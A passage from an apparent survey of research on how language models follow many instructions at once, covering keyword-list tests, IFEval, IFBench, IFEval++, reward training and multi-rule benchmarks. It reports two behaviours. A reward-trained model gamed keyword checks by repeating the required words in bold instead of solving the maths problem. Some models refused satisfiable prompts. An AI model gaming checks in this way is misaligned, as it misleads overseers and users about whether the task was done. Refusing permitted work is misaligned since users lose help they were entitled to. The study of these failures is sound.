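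The results for thousands of words are less certain. If Arize generated five reports for each list length, as it did with the older models, GPT-5.5's 92 calls would cover only 18 lengths, and some of those calls were trial runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 56 calls would cover 11. A single refusal among five reports lowers the average by up to 20 points, so the list length at which a dip or a limit appears could easily change in another run.

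The longer lists also use different words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues chose business terms and kept the hardest 500. A list of 10,000 can't consist of business terms alone, though Arize's filter removed some of the words that would fit worst in a business report. Ordinary words may be easier to use than "subrogation", but unrelated ones are harder to fit into a report, so it is hard to tell whether the new vocabulary made the task easier or harder. Because the vocabulary changed, the 99% result at 5,000 words isn't simply a continuation of the original curve.

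There is also little evidence that the long reports are worth reading. Arize used Claude to check coherence but doesn't publish the scores. If one word in three came from the list, a report with 5,000 required words would be about 15,000 words long, and every word on the list would have to fit somewhere in it.

Arize has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells verification tools. It concludes in the article that long instruction files for AI agents are now practical and that the remaining problem is verification. But it admits that keywords are only a stand-in for other instructions, and it has released its code and data so others can check the results. The project cost $209. Arize said it would turn the work into a formal paper, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and no one appears to have published a similar run with GPT-6 Astra or other later models.

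### Fifty missing words

GPT-5.5's 99% is coverage, and on a list this long it says little about the all-keywords rate. At 99%, a report with 5,000 required words lacks 50 of them on average. If omissions were independent, the chance of a complete report would be

$$0.99^{5000} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-22}$$

For an even chance of a complete report, each word would have to appear with probability

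$$0.5^{1/5000} \approx 0.99986$$

so the model would have to miss fewer than one word per report on average. At 97.8% coverage of 250 words, o3's result in 2025, the same calculation gives a complete report about once in 260 attempts.

However, Arize doesn't report how the omissions were distributed. Four complete reports and one missing 250 required words would also average 99%, and the all-keywords rate would be 80%.

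The 100% at 500 words is more encouraging, since it implies that every report was complete, apart from rounding. But five out of five is weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. A model that produced a complete report only 55% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing five in a row.

Other kinds of rules show the same gap between following most of them and following all of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on prompts containing 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one, according to Kutomanov's later review of the field, *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

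Li and colleagues' Divide and Conquer should fix missing keywords in a few rounds. The best models of 2025 used more than 99% of the words on lists of 50, so a second round for the 50 missing words should leave out at most one or two, and a third should usually include those.

### Replacing words in meaningless text

As IFScale adds keywords, the writing task also becomes harder, because each extra word has to fit into the same coherent report as all the others. Kutomanov, an independent researcher, argues that such tests therefore can't show how many instructions a model can handle. If a model omits "electromyography" from a report about mergers, it may have lost track of the word or failed to find a place for it.

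In Kutomanov's alternative, the model copies text instead of writing it. It receives a random sequence of short nouns and a list of replacement rules, and it has to apply every rule as it copies. With the rules "james -> hang" and "reign -> steal", "reign cab reign luck" becomes "steal cab steal luck". The replacement words never occur in the original text, so no rule affects another. There is exactly one correct answer, and a program can check each replacement separately, along with its position in the text and its rule's position in the list.

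Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 2,958 of these tasks, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. The tasks contained 642,430 replacements in total. The number of rules alone doesn't determine how hard a prompt is. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right when the text contained only eight different words, so that every word had to change. It got nearly all of them right when the text contained 64 different words, even though that text was longer.

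To separate the influences, Kutomanov models the log-odds of a correct replacement,

$$\eta = \ln\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

where π is the probability that the replacement is right. Zero means an even chance, and 2.94 means 95%. The estimated effects are as follows.

| Change | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Twice as many rules | −0.43 |
| Rule in 65th to 128th place instead of first | −1.05 |
| Twice as long a text, beyond about 270 words, at the start of the answer | −1.60 |
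| Every word needs replacing, instead of very few | About −9.3 |

The study's main result is a capacity of 37 to 38 rules, plus or minus about six, at a 95% success rate. When every word of the text needs replacing, the capacity is 18 to 19 rules.

These numbers are easy to misread. They don't mean that GPT-4o mini gets 5% of replacements wrong once the list has 38 rules. Kutomanov starts from the easiest conditions, the beginning of a short text with few replacements, where the estimated log-odds are 18.81. Because some tasks are harder than others, an overall success rate of 95% requires 4.97 instead of 2.94. This leaves 13.84 to spend. The capacity is the number of rules m at which the costs of the whole list add up to that amount:

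$$0.43 \log_2 m + \sum_{r=2}^{m} 0.041\,(r^{0.74} - 1) = 13.84$$

The first term is the cost of a longer list, and the sum adds a cost for the position of every rule after the first. The solution is about 38. But a single replacement depends on the position of its own rule, not on the positions of all the others. For the last of 38 rules, the same estimates give

$$18.81 - 0.43 \log_2 38 - 0.041\,(38^{0.74} - 1) \approx 16$$

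which corresponds to a success rate far above 99.99%. Kutomanov does explain that the capacity isn't the point where a single replacement succeeds 95% of the time, although the abstract reads as if it were. The number may be useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but so far there is only one such model. It isn't a safe length for a list of rules.

The study's more useful finding is that losing track of rules and losing track of the text are separate problems. In about a third of the tasks, GPT-4o mini skipped or merged lines or stopped early, and everything after that point counted as wrong. Each doubling of the text multiplied the odds of such a failure by about 11. The number of rules made no difference when text length and the share of words to be replaced stayed the same. Output length may likewise matter more than list length in explaining the unfinished reports in Arize's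 rerun, though GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model and its output included a notice that it was stopping.

Copying with replacements is also a different skill from writing with required words. Each replacement has one correct place, while a keyword can go anywhere in a report, and a model can make room for it by writing more. In IFScale, GPT-4o mini used about 33 words from a list of 50 and 42 from a list of 100. These numbers are close to Kutomanov's 38, but probably by coincidence, since that figure comes from adding up effects measured on a different task. IFScale doesn't fix the length of the report. To separate the two problems for keywords, researchers could ask for the same 500 words in reports of several fixed lengths.

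## Whether success survives a reworded or unfamiliar request

Jaroslawicz and colleagues varied the length of the list but not the wording of the request. Users phrase the same request in many ways and add their own rules. A model may do well on a popular test because it was trained on that kind of prompt, then fail when a user asks for something slightly different.

### IFEval and its 25 rule types

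*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the most popular test of this kind. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check. The rules belong to 25 types, four of which form a "keywords" group.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | A blog post on dog training with the words "finale" and "less" |
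| Keyword frequency | A fairy tale with the word "replied" at least twice |
| Exclusion | A rap without "Yo", "check" or "peace" |
| Letter frequency | A tweet with at least four # signs |

The other types cover matters such as length, layout, language, capital letters and commas.

The main score, like the all-keywords rate, is the share of prompts for which the response follows every rule. The second, like coverage, is the share of individual rules followed. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the first and 83.6% on the second. Zhou and colleagues also define a loose version, in which a response passes if it would comply without its first line, its last line or its asterisks. This keeps an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from making a response fail, but it can also pass a text that is one line too long.

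In tests for *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 95.9% on the strict version. Newer models therefore have little room to improve, and even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%.

### Turning the checks into training rewards

A program that can grade a test can also grade practice attempts. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe how to train a model this way in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They attach up to six rules to an ordinary request, have the model write 16 responses, and let a program reward each response for the rules it follows. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for the same prompt:

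$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the only rule is to use "garlic" and four of the 16 responses do, those four get an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. Unlike the fine-tuning objective that Lu and colleagues criticised, this objective depends directly on whether the keyword appears.

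If all 16 responses to a prompt get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Replay Failures as Successes* that this often happens when a prompt has many rules and only a perfect response earns a reward. Rewarding the share of rules followed avoids the problem but gives the same reward to responses that broke different rules. They solve this by editing the request afterwards. If the request asks for garlic, rice and milk but the response leaves out milk, they remove milk from the request and also train on the response as a success.

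Reward training works well on keyword rules. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its score on IFEval's keyword group rose from 79.3% to 95.4%. But the training used IFEval's own rule types. Leaving out the keyword rules lowered the overall IFEval score more than leaving out rules about layout or capital letters. Models also consistently scored lower when the numbers in the training rules fell in a different range from those in the test, for example when they were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. *VerIF* (2025) reports that its reward training improved results on most IFEval rule types, including some that were not in the training data, but that the gains were larger for trained types such as keywords and length.

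Most developers publish IFEval scores, which gives them a reason to train on these rules. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data from IFEval's list of rule types. A score of 95% may therefore partly reflect training on those 25 types.

This kind of training can also teach a model to pass the program's checks without doing what the user asked. One prompt contained a maths problem about the price of flowers and required the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model wrote the five words in bold over and over instead of solving the problem. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second model that judged the quality of each response and adjusted the reward. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to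 31.6 but removed most of the improvement on unfamiliar rules.

### IFBench

To measure performance on unfamiliar rules, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench. It has 300 prompts with one or two rules each, drawn from 58 new types, and most of the requests come from real conversations with chatbots. Several of the new types involve keywords:

- use one keyword once, a second twice, a third three times and a fourth five times;
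- use a keyword in a particular sentence;
- use it as a particular word of a particular sentence;
- use it as both the second word and the second-to-last word of the response.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. The table shows strict percentage scores on the two tests. The first two rows come from *STAIF* (2026), a paper on another training method, and the rest come from Pyatkin and colleagues.

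| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 39.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before reward training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reward training | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after reward training | 87.8 | 53.7 |

The last row shows how narrow this skill can be. The small Qwen model beat GPT-4.1 on IFBench but solved only 15% of the primary-school maths problems in another test. It had received no other training as an assistant.

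Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two columns that most models overfit to IFEval. The evidence is mixed, because they also chose the new rules to be difficult. One type requires every word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which would be hard however familiar the rule was. The experiment with different number ranges is clearer evidence of a practice effect because it kept the rules the same, but it covers only one small model.

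A sample item from Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* shows how a keyword rule gets harder when it sets the number of uses. The response had to use "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times. The model, which the lab doesn't name, got the first three right. It used "labyrinth" thirteen times, ten of them in five repetitions of "labyrinth within labyrinth". It used "paradox" only four times, or five if "paradoxical" counts. The response would still have passed a test that checked only whether each word appeared.

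Scores have risen a great deal since 2025. In *IFBench Benchmark*, an undated ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.3 scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. The strongest models of late 2026 either scored lower or are missing from the ranking.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress reflects a general ability to follow new rules. IFBench has been public since July 2025, and so has IFTrain, a set of 29 further rule types that Pyatkin and colleagues released for training. The two sets overlap more than their description suggests. IFTrain includes the rule about placing a keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence, in almost the same words as IFBench. It also includes a shorter version of the counting rule, which requires one keyword once and another twice. These keyword rules are therefore familiar to any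 model trained on IFTrain, including the two models in the table.

### IFEval++ and reliable@k

Dong and colleagues took a different approach. They kept IFEval's rule types and made small changes to the prompts. Their test, IFEval++, has 541 groups of ten prompts, each made up of an IFEval prompt and nine close variants. A language model wrote three variants in each of three ways:

1. **Rewording.** The request and its rules stay the same, but the phrasing changes.
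2. **Adding a distraction.** The prompt gains a formatting request that doesn't conflict with the original rules and doesn't count towards the score.
3. **Changing the rule or task.** A rule gets new values, such as different keywords. If a rule has no values to change, the task changes instead.

GPT-5 mini then checked that each variant could be satisfied and matched the scoring program. It caught 99.9% of 3,000 variants with deliberate errors, though accidental errors may be harder to spot. The researchers also corrected some of IFEval's own prompts. In one, the instruction was to use a letter at least six times, but the program required fewer than six.

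For a group of k prompts with responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the measure is

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{pass}(y_j) = k\right]$$

A group's score is 1 if the model passes every prompt in the group and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is the average over all groups.

Here is an example with k = 4. The original prompt is from IFEval, while the variants and results are invented.

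| Version | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post for kids about training a dog. Include "finale" and "less". | Pass |
| Reworded | Explain dog training to children in a blog post that uses the words "finale" and "less". | Pass |
| Distraction | The original, plus "Leave a blank line between paragraphs." | Pass |
| Changed rule | The original, but with "finale", "less" and "orbit". | Fail: no "orbit" |

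Average coverage is 92% because only the last response is missing a keyword. The all-keywords rate is 75%, but reliable@4 is 0 because the model failed one of the four versions.

As with coverage and the all-keywords rate, much depends on whether the failures cluster. Suppose a model is given four such groups of four prompts and fails four of the 16 prompts. If all four failures are in one group, reliable@4 is 75%, and the user can learn to avoid that kind of request. If each group has one failure, reliable@4 is 0%, and any of the four kinds of request could fail.

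### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary models and 26 with downloadable weights. The table compares percentage accuracy on the original prompts with percentage reliable@10. The drop is relative to the original score, so Qwen3-0.6B's 61.8% drop is a loss of about 36 percentage points.

| Model | Original prompts | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
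| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

GPT-5 had the smallest drop. Gemma ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten versions, so the most accurate model isn't always the most reliable.

Some drop is inevitable, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each version, it would pass all ten only

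$$0.959^{10} \approx 66\%$$

of the time. It did better than that, so its failures tend to fall in the same groups. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that small changes confuse the model.

Ten attempts at the same prompt are a better baseline for judging results on ten versions of it. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of the original prompts, even with random sampling. Without random sampling, it passed all ten versions only 71.0% of the time. Variation between prompts evidently causes failures beyond those due to chance.

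Rewording caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed rules or tasks and 86.5% for distractions. The changed rules tended to be harder because the researchers had asked for more challenging values, so some of those failures may reflect difficulty rather than inconsistency.

### Keyword rules compared with the others

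Dong and colleagues report results by rule type for six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. They describe the first figure for each type as standard accuracy, but the numbers are consistent with an average over all ten versions. For example, GPT-5's 99.7% on inclusion matches 389 successes in 390 responses.

| Rule type | Six models: average, then all ten | GPT-5: average, then all ten |
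|---|---|---|
| Title in a given format | 99.1 → 96.0 | 99.5 → 97.3 |
| Keyword inclusion | 98.0 → 89.7 | 99.7 → 97.4 |
| Keyword exclusion | 94.3 → 69.8 | 97.3 → 75.0 |
| Keyword frequency | 93.1 → 68.0 | 97.9 → 84.6 |
| Number of words | 89.7 → 63.3 | 96.0 → 88.0 |
| Capital letters only | 79.7 → 38.7 | 80.4 → 44.0 |

Keyword inclusion is one of the more reliable instruction types, losing 8.3 points compared with an average of 18.3 across all 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every version of every inclusion prompt. But IFEval prompts require only a few words at a time, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle long lists.

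Exclusion and frequency each lost about 25 points. GPT-5's result on exclusion matches 13 failures in 480 responses, spread over 12 of the 48 groups. A user who got a good result from one of these prompts would therefore have learned little about which variant would fail. One possible reason is that a small change to the task can make a forbidden word much more natural to use, which greatly increased the risk of a violation in Rana's experiment.

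### Making the weaker models more reliable

Telling a model it is highly skilled at following instructions did not improve reliability. More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on other variants of IFEval prompts raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to above 45%, while the same amount of training on general instructions lowered it slightly.

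Dong and colleagues got the best results from checking and retrying. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B rose from 52.5% to more than 71.0%, which was Llama 3.3 70B's score with one response. The gains levelled off at about 12 responses.

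## Keywords combined with other rules in 2026 tests

The prompts in IFEval and IFEval++ contain only a few rules each, but real requests often contain more. A shop may want a product description that uses five given words, has three paragraphs, stays under 150 words and never mentions a competitor. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how well 15 models follow up to 12 such rules at the same time.

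### Twelve rules from a pool of 36

Vasileva's test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of rule, all of which a program can check. They include required and forbidden words, exact numbers of sentences or paragraphs, tables, sums and acrostics. In one sample prompt, the model must write an essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

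A program draws the rules at random and discards combinations that no text could satisfy, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone". It discards about a third of four-rule combinations and about 98% of twelve-rule combinations.

The two main measures are the per-rule rate, which is the share of individual rules that the responses follow, and the all-rules rate, which is the share of responses that follow every rule. They correspond to coverage and the all-keywords rate, respectively.

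The table gives both rates in percent over all prompts that can be satisfied. The last column shows the smallest number of rules at which a model follows all of them less than half the time.

| Model | Per-rule rate | All-rules rate | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6 | 24.1 | 3 |
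| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4 | 22.4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 1 |

A prompt with twelve rules counts twelve times in the overall per-rule rate but once in the all-rules rate. DeepSeek's identical figures therefore don't mean that each of its responses followed either every rule or none.

DeepSeek V4 Pro could use several hundred keywords in one report in Arize's rerun, but in this test its compliance fell below half with only three mixed rules.

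Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six rules. This describes only the two best models, since 12 of the 15 fall below 50% at three rules or fewer, and even 50% is a low bar for reliability. Vasileva also suggests that GPT-5.5 can meet a 90% target with about six rules. That can't be right for the all-rules rate, because GPT-5.5's per-rule rate at six rules is 85.8% and the all-rules rate is never higher than the per-rule rate.

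### Keyword rules alone and in company

One of the 36 types, labeled L2 in the paper, is keyword inclusion with a short list of words. The next table compares L2 with other types, using averages over the 15 models.

| Rule | Alone (%) | Average over 1 to 12 rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Include all the given words | 98 | 80 |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | 99 | 67 |
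| Write an exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Spell a word with the sentences' first letters | 99 | 50 |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Never repeat a word | 47 | 28 |

Keyword inclusion holds up better than most rules. Vasileva gives its success rate as 80.1%, averaged over all prompts, from one rule to twelve. The figure appears in a passage on why many models level off when a prompt contains twelve rules, so a reader could easily mistake it for the success rate in prompts with many rules. The same passage gives 89.7% for leaving out a word, while an appendix gives 87.4% for that rule in prompts with eight or more rules.

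In prompts with at least eight rules, only three types of rule kept more than 80% of their starting rate. Keyword inclusion wasn't one of them, so its rate must have fallen to about 78% or less, though it stayed above half of its starting rate.

The failures themselves look unusual. Besides passing or failing a response, the program gives it a score between 0 and 1 for partial success. For keyword inclusion, the average score is only 2.1 points above the pass rate, so the 19.9% of responses that failed must have scored

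$$\frac{0.021}{0.199} \approx 0.11$$

on average. A response with two out of three required words would presumably score 0.67. Most of the failed responses therefore seem to have contained hardly any of the words, as one would expect from a refusal or an unfinished answer. This is a different problem from the single omissions common in CommonGen.

Refusals may also explain part of why models score higher on exclusion than on inclusion. A refusal usually contains none of the forbidden words, so it passes an exclusion rule, but it fails an inclusion rule because it contains none of the required words either.

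Vasileva also kept some impossible prompts to find out which rule the models would break. When a prompt banned a letter that appeared in the required words, the models included the words 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt, and obeyed the ban 0% to 7% of the time. There were few prompts of this kind, but the models still included the words more often than they obeyed the ban when the prompts had up to six more rules.

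### Are the failures independent?

Across the 15 models, the average per-rule rate fell steadily as prompts gained rules. Vasileva fitted this formula to the results for one to eight rules:

$$\text{per-rule rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Here k is the number of rules, and each extra rule multiplies the rate by 0.922. The formula also predicted the results for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight rules, it gives

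$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{7} \approx 41\%$$

The models followed all eight rules in 5.7% of responses. Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so that the chance of following every rule is roughly the product of the separate chances. But eight independent rules at 41% would all succeed together only

$$0.41^8 \approx 0.08\%$$

of the time. The observed rate is about 70 times as high.

Much of the gap comes from averaging very different models. At eight rules, the per-rule rate was 80.2% for GPT-5.5 and 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. The averages of 41% for individual rules and 5.7% for all eight together don't describe a typical model, although the abstract reads as if they do.

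Differences in difficulty between the rules are a less promising explanation. If a model always followed half of the rule types and never followed the other half, its per-rule rate would be 50%. If a program drew two rules at random from a large pool, the model would follow both in a quarter of the prompts, which is 0.5 squared. Uneven difficulty raises the all-rules rate only if easy rules tend to appear in the same prompts. The filter for impossible combinations often keeps apart rules about sentence and word counts, many of which are hard. This probably spreads the hard rules more evenly over the prompts, which would lower the rate.

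Failures in the same response are also correlated. For 601 pairs of rules, Vasileva calculated the correlation in each language model and took the median over the models. These medians average 0.067. Even a correlation this small matters with eight rules, because they form 28 pairs. The table shows its effect under the beta-binomial, a simple statistical model of clustered failures that assumes the same correlation for every pair.

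| Assumption | All eight rules followed (%) |
|---|---|
| Every model at 41%, independent failures | 0.08 |
| Each model at its own rate, independent failures | 1.5 |
| Each model at its own rate, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7 |
| Observed | 5.7 |

Even this leaves more than half of the observed rate unexplained. The paper's own prediction, which assumes independence, is also about four percentage points too low at eight rules. Individual models do better than independence predicts too. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 80.2% of the rules in five-rule prompts. If it followed each rule independently, it would follow all five in about 33% of prompts, but it did so in at least 50%.

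Some of the correlation is mechanical. A rule on sentence count and an acrostic both depend on the number of sentences, so a response with the wrong number can fail both. These two rules have a correlation of 0.50. More generally, rules fail together when the whole response fails, as when a model refuses. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, even though those prompts could be satisfied. The median over models hides such behaviour if only a few models show it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed 30.2% of rules at this level, had followed either all or none of the rules in each response, it alone would have added two points to the average.

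An older test without these complications fits independence much better. *When Instructions Multiply* introduced ManyIFEval, which combines up to ten compatible rules from 15 of IFEval's types. It keeps the same 216 writing tasks at every number of rules, so the tasks can't explain a decline. At ten rules, GPT-4o followed 85% of them individually, and independence predicts that it would follow all ten in

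$$0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$$

of responses. The observed rate was 21%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prediction and the result were both 48%. The prediction works only with success rates measured at the same number of rules. With rates measured for each rule alone, it missed by 34 percentage points on average, because each rule also becomes harder when others accompany it.

### Answer tags and output limits

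Vasileva asked the models to put the final text between answer tags so the program could ignore any reasoning outside them. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%.

For these models, the score partly measures the reasoning. A response that obeys a ban on the letter "k" fails if the reasoning contains the phrase "no letter k". Under an inclusion rule, an essay that leaves out a required word would pass if the reasoning repeats the full list.

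The limit on output length also affected the results. Most models had 4,096 tokens for each response, including any reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five rules instead of three. Claude also benefited from the scoring, because Vasileva excluded the 340 Claude prompts that Anthropic's safety filter blocked but counted refusals written by the models themselves as failures.

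The ranking is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model. The keyword checks seem sound. An audit of an earlier version with 30 rule types found errors in about 10% of the reported failures, but none in the checks for required or forbidden words.

### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to write a plan before the answer. It made no consistent difference compared with ordinary prompts under the same output limit. GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven rules with the instruction, instead of eight without it.

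The second remedy asked the model to check and revise its own response. The all-rules rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not improve for Claude Opus 4.7. As with retries, this let a model handle at most one or two more rules before its all-rules rate fell below half.

For the third, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each had five attempts, and a prompt counted as a success if any attempt followed every rule. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 33% would rise to 86%, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, compared with predictions of 51 to 54. The five texts differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. After two or three failures, another attempt is therefore less likely to succeed than it would be if attempts were independent, and the user may do better to drop or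 relax a rule.

Li and colleagues' Divide and Conquer asks only for the missing keywords. It is harder to use when keywords are combined with other rules, because adding a sentence with a missing keyword may break a rule on the number of sentences.

### Judge models and program checks

Many tests of instruction following use a language model to judge responses. ManyIFEval's rules can be checked with code, so its developers could compare the two methods on the same responses. The table gives the share of responses that followed every rule.

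| Rules in the prompt | According to the program | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

With ten rules, the judge reported a success rate three times the actual one. The program's figures match GPT-4o's results in the test, so GPT-4o was apparently grading its own answers.

The error grows with the number of rules because a response passes whenever the judge misses every mistake in it. If failures are independent, the program's 0.213 corresponds to a pass rate of about 86% per rule, and the judge's 0.657 to about 96%. Assuming it raised no false alarms, the judge detected fewer than a third of the broken rules. A stronger judge than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would presumably detect more.

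Such mistakes matter when a judge also selects the text that a user receives. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write responses to prompts with up to ten rules and then revise each response five times. On prompts with ten rules, the first drafts followed 66% of the rules. The rate rose to 70% when Llama picked the best revision and to 75% when a program did. Llama's judgements of individual rules were 73% accurate, so its selection lost about half of the possible gain.

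A system can avoid much of this loss by using a program for the words, lengths and layout, and a judge only for the tone.

### Do the rules conflict?

Two rules may be hard to combine even when a text can satisfy both. Elder and colleagues call such a pair a soft conflict and give the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They attribute falling success rates partly to longer lists of rules containing more of these conflicts.

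To measure this, they take each pair of rules from a prompt, have the model respond to the same question with only those two rules, and count how often it breaks at least one of them. If $c_{ij}$ is that count for rules i and j, a prompt with k rules has the score

$$\text{conflict score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}$$

| Number of rules | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
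| Score divided by k − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation with success | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

The score sums over k(k − 1) ordered pairs of rules but divides by only k, so it grows in proportion to k − 1 even if no pair becomes harder. Elder and colleagues treat the rising score as evidence of growing conflict, but the increase disappears in the second row, which removes this effect. This is expected, because the researchers made the shorter lists by randomly deleting rules from the lists of ten. A longer list has more chances of a conflict because it contains more pairs, but those pairs are no harder.

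The score also doesn't separate conflict from difficulty. If a model breaks one rule 10% of the time and another 15% of the time, it will break at least one in 23.5% of responses even if the failures are independent. Only failures beyond that level would indicate a conflict, and measuring them would require results for each rule alone. The strong correlation at two rules is also unsurprising because the prompt contains only one pair, so the score comes from repeating the same task whose success it is supposed to predict.

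Soft conflicts do exist, and a programming test in *When Instructions Multiply* probably contains one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line of code within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when five other rules were added. One of those five required a licence notice, whose long lines may have caused the drop. The negative correlation that Purpura and colleagues found between required and forbidden words may be another case.

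Vasileva found little evidence that rules often conflict. A negative correlation would suggest that following one rule made it harder to follow the other, but only one of the 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05. However, the filter had already removed impossible combinations, so the result is reassuring mainly for people who have already checked their rules for contradictions. A correlation within responses can also miss a conflict that makes both rules harder to follow.

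### Up to 160 rules in a short essay

*Prompt Design at Scale* used prompts that asked for a short essay and combined five fixed rules with 5 to 155 keyword rules, each requiring or banning a word. The fixed rules set a word-count range, the first word, the closing sentence and the exact number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule, out of 160 essays per cell.

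| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

More chances to fail can't explain the whole decline, as with GPT-3.5 on Li and colleagues' longer lists. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept to its failure rate of 6.2% for every ten rules, it would have followed all 40 rules in at least 75% of essays, but it did so in 23.8%.

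These results seem to conflict with Arize's rerun, in which newer models used all 500 words on a list. The models differ, but the length limit probably matters too. An IFScale report can grow with its word list, while a short essay has to fit dozens of required words within its limit without using any banned ones.

The study also compared rules written in Markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table. Markdown gave no model a reliable advantage over plain text. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at five of the six list lengths, and at 160 rules its compliance was 4.8 percentage points higher with plain text than with Markdown.

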